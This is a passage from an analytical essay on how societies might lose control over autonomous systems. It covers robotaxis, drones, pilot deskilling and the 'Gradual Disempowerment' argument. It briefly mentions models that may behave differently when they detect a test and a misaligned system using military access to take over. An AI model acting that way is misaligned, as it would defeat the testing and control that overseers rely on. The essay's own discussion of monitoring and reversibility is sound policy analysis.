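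Better engineering and tighter limits are usually the remedy for accidents, as with Waymo's recalls. The remedies for misuse are laws, export controls and the prosecution of people who give unlawful orders. More accurate recognition software would not protect civilians from a commander who deliberately targets a petrol station, and might make her attack more accurate.

Neither kind of remedy is enough for a system that works against its overseers. Such a system may behave differently when it detects a test, as some of Anthropic's newer models may have done. The better protection is to restrict what the system can reach and keep the means of stopping it out of its control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should centre on staged deployment and live monitoring, with permission to operate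 that has to be renewed. Robotaxi companies already work partly this way, expanding city by city under permits that California, at least, has been willing to suspend.

These causes can also combine, as Grey and Segerie acknowledge. If a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, that is an accident, but the person who sent it over a village may also be guilty of misuse. Misuse could also lead to loss of control if someone instructed a general-purpose model to evade control. Investigators would then need to establish what the person ordered and what the system did beyond the order, which may be impossible if a drone sent back no video and exploded on impact.

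## Could gradual delegation end in a loss that cannot be reversed?

People could also lose control of machines that never work against them, by handing over one task after another, each time for a good reason, until they could no longer take the tasks back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the best-known version of this argument. It is about the economy, culture and government as a whole, not taxis or drones, but one can check each step against machines already in use.

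### The argument, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why governments and markets serve people. The first is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and the second is that governments and markets need people to keep them running. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them fairly content, while a state funded by oil has less reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

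"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that competition rewards firms and states that replace people with AI, while those that refuse fall behind. In this account, institutions that have replaced people depend less on human labour and consent, so people lose the means to correct them. A strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the strikers, and companies that profit from automation can spend some of the money on influencing the rules. Eventually, going back becomes so difficult that the loss is "effectively irreversible".

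Gradual delegation could end in an irreversible loss of control even if every machine followed its instructions, because society as a whole could still drift away from what people want. Grey and Segerie call such risks *systemic* because they arise from how AI fits into society and no single person or company intends them.

### Wages and survival

The pressure to replace people is much weaker in transport than in war. A robotaxi company saves the driver's pay, usually the largest cost of a taxi ride. A rival that keeps its drivers may have to charge more and may go out of business, but its passengers can still travel. A city can also relieve the pressure by imposing the same rule on every company, as Minneapolis has considered doing with safety monitors.

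Some of this pressure may already be visible in Los Angeles. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports data from the company Gridwise showing that the city's ride-hailing drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing fits the argument but doesn't prove that Waymo was the cause.

An army that requires pilots to control its drones until impact may lose most of them to jamming, and lose soldiers as a result. No authority can impose the same rule on both sides of a war. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence to fall behind those that give more power to AI.

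### What would stop working tomorrow?

Whether institutions have come to depend on machines instead of people is easier to judge by imagining that the machines disappeared overnight.

By August 2026, robotaxis accounted for about 15 per cent of the value of ride-hailing orders in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 per cent in Phoenix. Darth Sahara (2026) reported these estimates by the market research firm YipitData in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*. A year earlier, The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) gave a YipitData figure of 27 per cent for San Francisco. The earlier figure may cover a smaller area, so the difference doesn't show that the share has fallen.

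A city's dependence on robotaxis grows much faster than their share of rides. If robotaxis provide a share *m* of all rides and then disappear, human drivers must take on extra work equal to *m*/(1 − *m*) of what they do now. At 15 per cent, that is about 18 per cent more work, which drivers could probably manage within days by working longer hours, especially in a city where they have recently lost work. At 50 per cent they would have to do twice as much work as before, and at 80 per cent five times as much.

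Some of the robotaxi rides might not need replacing. YipitData (2026) studied 268 unusually heavy early users of Waymo and found that their total rides rose by 11 per cent in a year. Their Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate as those of people who had never used Waymo. At least some of their robotaxi rides therefore seem to be extra journeys, and these users still use human drivers.

Waymo partly withdrew its service in California from May 2026, when it paused freeway rides for more than two months. According to Hubbard, its rides in the state averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 13 per cent below April's peak, then reached a record of about 357,000 a week in September. The pause may not explain the whole dip, but the public seems to have coped with it.

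Waymo's cars still depend on people too. The company refused to tell Senator Markey how often its staff help, but it reports some of that help in filings with California's utilities commission. Hubbard reports that remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 206 miles. The rate was the same in the previous quarter.

Warehouses would have more trouble doing without robots. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that robots help in some way with about three-quarters of Amazon's deliveries. In many of its buildings, staff could not fetch the goods themselves, because the robots store shelves in blocks with no aisles for people. Amazon would have to rearrange the floors, and parcels would probably arrive late for months. The company depends heavily on these robots, but it still controls them, because it can stop any of them whenever it likes.

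In war, depending on drones is different from depending on their software. Ukrainian officials estimated in 2025 that drones caused about 70 per cent of battlefield casualties, so neither the Ukrainian nor the Russian army could give them up now without risking disaster. But people pilot most of them. If an army removed only the autonomous guidance and its hit rate fell from 75 to 15 per cent, it would need five times as many drones for the same number of hits, which would be very expensive but not impossible.

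### Can people still do the job?

People can take a task back only if they still know how to do it. Bainbridge expected operators to lose the skills that automation leaves unused. The best evidence on this comes from airline pilots, who have flown with autopilots for decades.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with and without various automated systems. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Most could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, though few regularly practised without automation.

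The pilots were much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. None practised navigating without the flight computer, and when the researchers took it away, only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session tended to make more navigation errors.

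The researchers then blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, without warning. All 16 pilots said something was wrong and 15 diagnosed the problem, but 15 also followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off at least four times.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

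These two studies seem to conflict on whether pilots keep their basic handling skills, but this may be because they measured errors differently. Casner and colleagues recorded only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, while the larger study measured the size of each deviation and could detect a smaller loss. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) also found a loss of basic skill. Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. All three studies tested pilots at a single point in their careers, so they can't show how much skill any one pilot had lost.

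Practice can prevent much of this decline. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* reports that the US aviation regulator tells airlines to maintain their pilots' manual skills, and *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* reports that the airlines' association recommends regular manual flying. But in a survey of just over 20 airlines, described in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), 30 per cent admitted knowing little about how well their pilots fly by hand. Respondents said that many airlines discourage or prohibit practice on passenger flights. Pilots also avoid it because they fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes.

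Robotaxis pose less risk to human skill, because millions of people still drive every day. That could change if young people stop learning to drive. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and firms may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to replace it, even if AI can't do so yet. An army that closed its drone pilot schools because it expected AI to replace the pilots would lose its instructors as well.

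### From many people to a few

When software replaces drivers, control over driving passes to the company that writes the software. In California, Waymo provides all paid robotaxi rides, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. It gave about 51,000 rides a day there in September. If we assume a human driver gives 20 rides a day, Waymo's engineers now make decisions that about 2,500 drivers would otherwise have made separately.

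This is a transfer of control between people. It makes regulation easier in one way, because an order to one company changes how every car drives. But one large company can bargain with a city, withhold data and hire lobbyists far more effectively than 2,500 separate drivers.

A similar transfer within an army or a police force would be more dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues note that soldiers and police can refuse orders, which limits how badly a government can treat the population they come from. In August 1991, members of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup collapsed within days. A leader with enough autonomous weapons would need the consent of far fewer people. Everyone else would then lose a protection they had always had, even if every weapon did exactly what the leader wanted.

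Armies are a long way from an irreversible loss of control. Even a drone that selects its own target needs people to build, transport and launch it, and any of them could refuse. Counting how many people operations need over time would show whether that protection was shrinking.

### Lifts, trains and aircraft

Societies have already handed many tasks to machines while keeping the power to regulate those machines. In September 1945, a strike by lift operators and other building staff kept many New Yorkers from reaching their offices. Automatic lifts later took away the operators' power to disrupt the city in this way, much as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. But the city kept control of its lifts, because inspectors could still close an unsafe one.

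Driverless trains had a similar effect. Lille has run a driverless metro since 1983. In Paris, driverless lines 1 and 14 usually keep running when drivers on other lines strike. The drivers have lost some bargaining power, but public authorities still decide whether the trains run.

Regulators can withdraw a machine on which an industry depends, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. In March 2019, authorities around the world grounded the model after its flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. They took nearly 400 aircraft out of service within days of the second crash, and the United States kept the model grounded for 20 months. Boeing had only one large rival, but airlines had other types of aircraft to fly in the meantime.

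These precedents suggest that regulation can follow deployment, as long as people can do without the faulty machines while engineers repair them. A city can't do without all its lifts, but it rarely has to, because an inspector can close one while the others keep running. Robotaxis are different, since one bad update can affect every car at once. If they provided 80 per cent of a city's rides, a regulator might hesitate to order them off the road even for a serious fault.

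### When neither side can stop alone

In war, restraint by one side can help the other, whereas a city that bans driverless trains has no enemy to exploit the ban. In an invented example, two armies each launch 100 drones a day. Each can require its drones to keep a working link to the pilot until impact, so that someone can call off any attack. Because of jamming, an army hits 15 targets a day with this rule and 75 without it.

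| | Army B keeps the rule | Army B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Army A keeps the rule** | A hits 15, B hits 15 | A hits 15, B hits 75 |
| **Army A drops the rule** | A hits 75, B hits 15 | A hits 75, B hits 75 |

Each side lands 60 more hits a day by dropping the rule, whatever the other does. If both drop it, each suffers 75 hits a day instead of 15, and nobody can call off an attack once the link has failed. Both would do better if both kept the rule, but neither can safely return to it alone. A treaty would help only if each side could check that the other was complying, which would be hard.

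Military reliance on autonomous weapons need not be permanent. Wars end, and governments have given up weapons before. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons. But chemical weapons were easier to give up because they are of limited use against well-protected troops, whereas cheap drones are useful in nearly every battle. Armies will probably resist giving up autonomous weapons for as long as they fear an attack, which could be decades.

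### What critics say, and how the authors answer

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance and conflict, so society slides towards catastrophe almost unopposed. The record of robotaxis supports him. A school district in Austin and emergency services in San Francisco complained publicly. In November 2026, months after Waymo had ended its own pause on freeway driving, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Opposition to autonomous weapons has achieved much less. In Geneva, 98 states supported a binding agreement but did not get one.

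*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. Even if wages disappeared, people who own capital would still receive income. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies would see the danger coming and would be few enough to make a deal. The reply estimates that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is roughly a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It adds that people can deal with a slow problem as it emerges, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good.

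So far, the evidence from machines fits this reply better than it fits the full scenario. Robotaxis have moved control to a company, and drones attack for whoever launches them. But given the talks in Geneva, it looks optimistic to expect that a few leaders could make a deal.

In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors imagined several local governments in an arms race, each with a perfectly loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might find cleverer ways to make threats and commitments that rule out a settlement. The author was not certain which would happen, and said it depends on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

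Formal authority may not be enough to protect leaders either. The British government acts in the name of a king who makes almost none of its decisions. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious to almost everyone at the time.

In another exchange, about *Gradual Disempowerment* itself, an author mostly agreed with a critic that several features of the world made the scenario less likely. The author said much of the interest in the scenario comes from a belief that it makes an AI takeover more likely. This link seems plausible for weapons. An army that let software plan and launch attacks would give a misaligned system the access it needed to take over, and might no longer have enough trained people to replace the system.

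### Signs that going back is getting harder

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control over military AI may go unnoticed until people have already ceded their authority. It calls for a clear definition of disempowerment and repeated measurements that could detect it early. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and its role in lawmaking and the security forces, but acknowledge that nobody knows the critical thresholds.

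The time and cost of withdrawal are easier to measure directly with physical machines. A regulator could ask a robotaxi company to take a tenth of its cars off the road for a week at short notice, then measure how much longer passengers waited and how many drivers returned to work. An army could hold exercises with its autonomous guidance switched off and record how many extra drones and pilots it needed. Repeating such tests every year would show whether withdrawal was becoming slower or more expensive.

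The number of people who stay in practice also matters, whether they are taxi drivers, drone pilots or warehouse staff who can work without robots. The number of independent suppliers matters too, because a city with three robotaxi companies can suspend one and still have two. A more worrying sign would be a regulator that knew of a serious danger but left the machines running because the public could no longer do without them.
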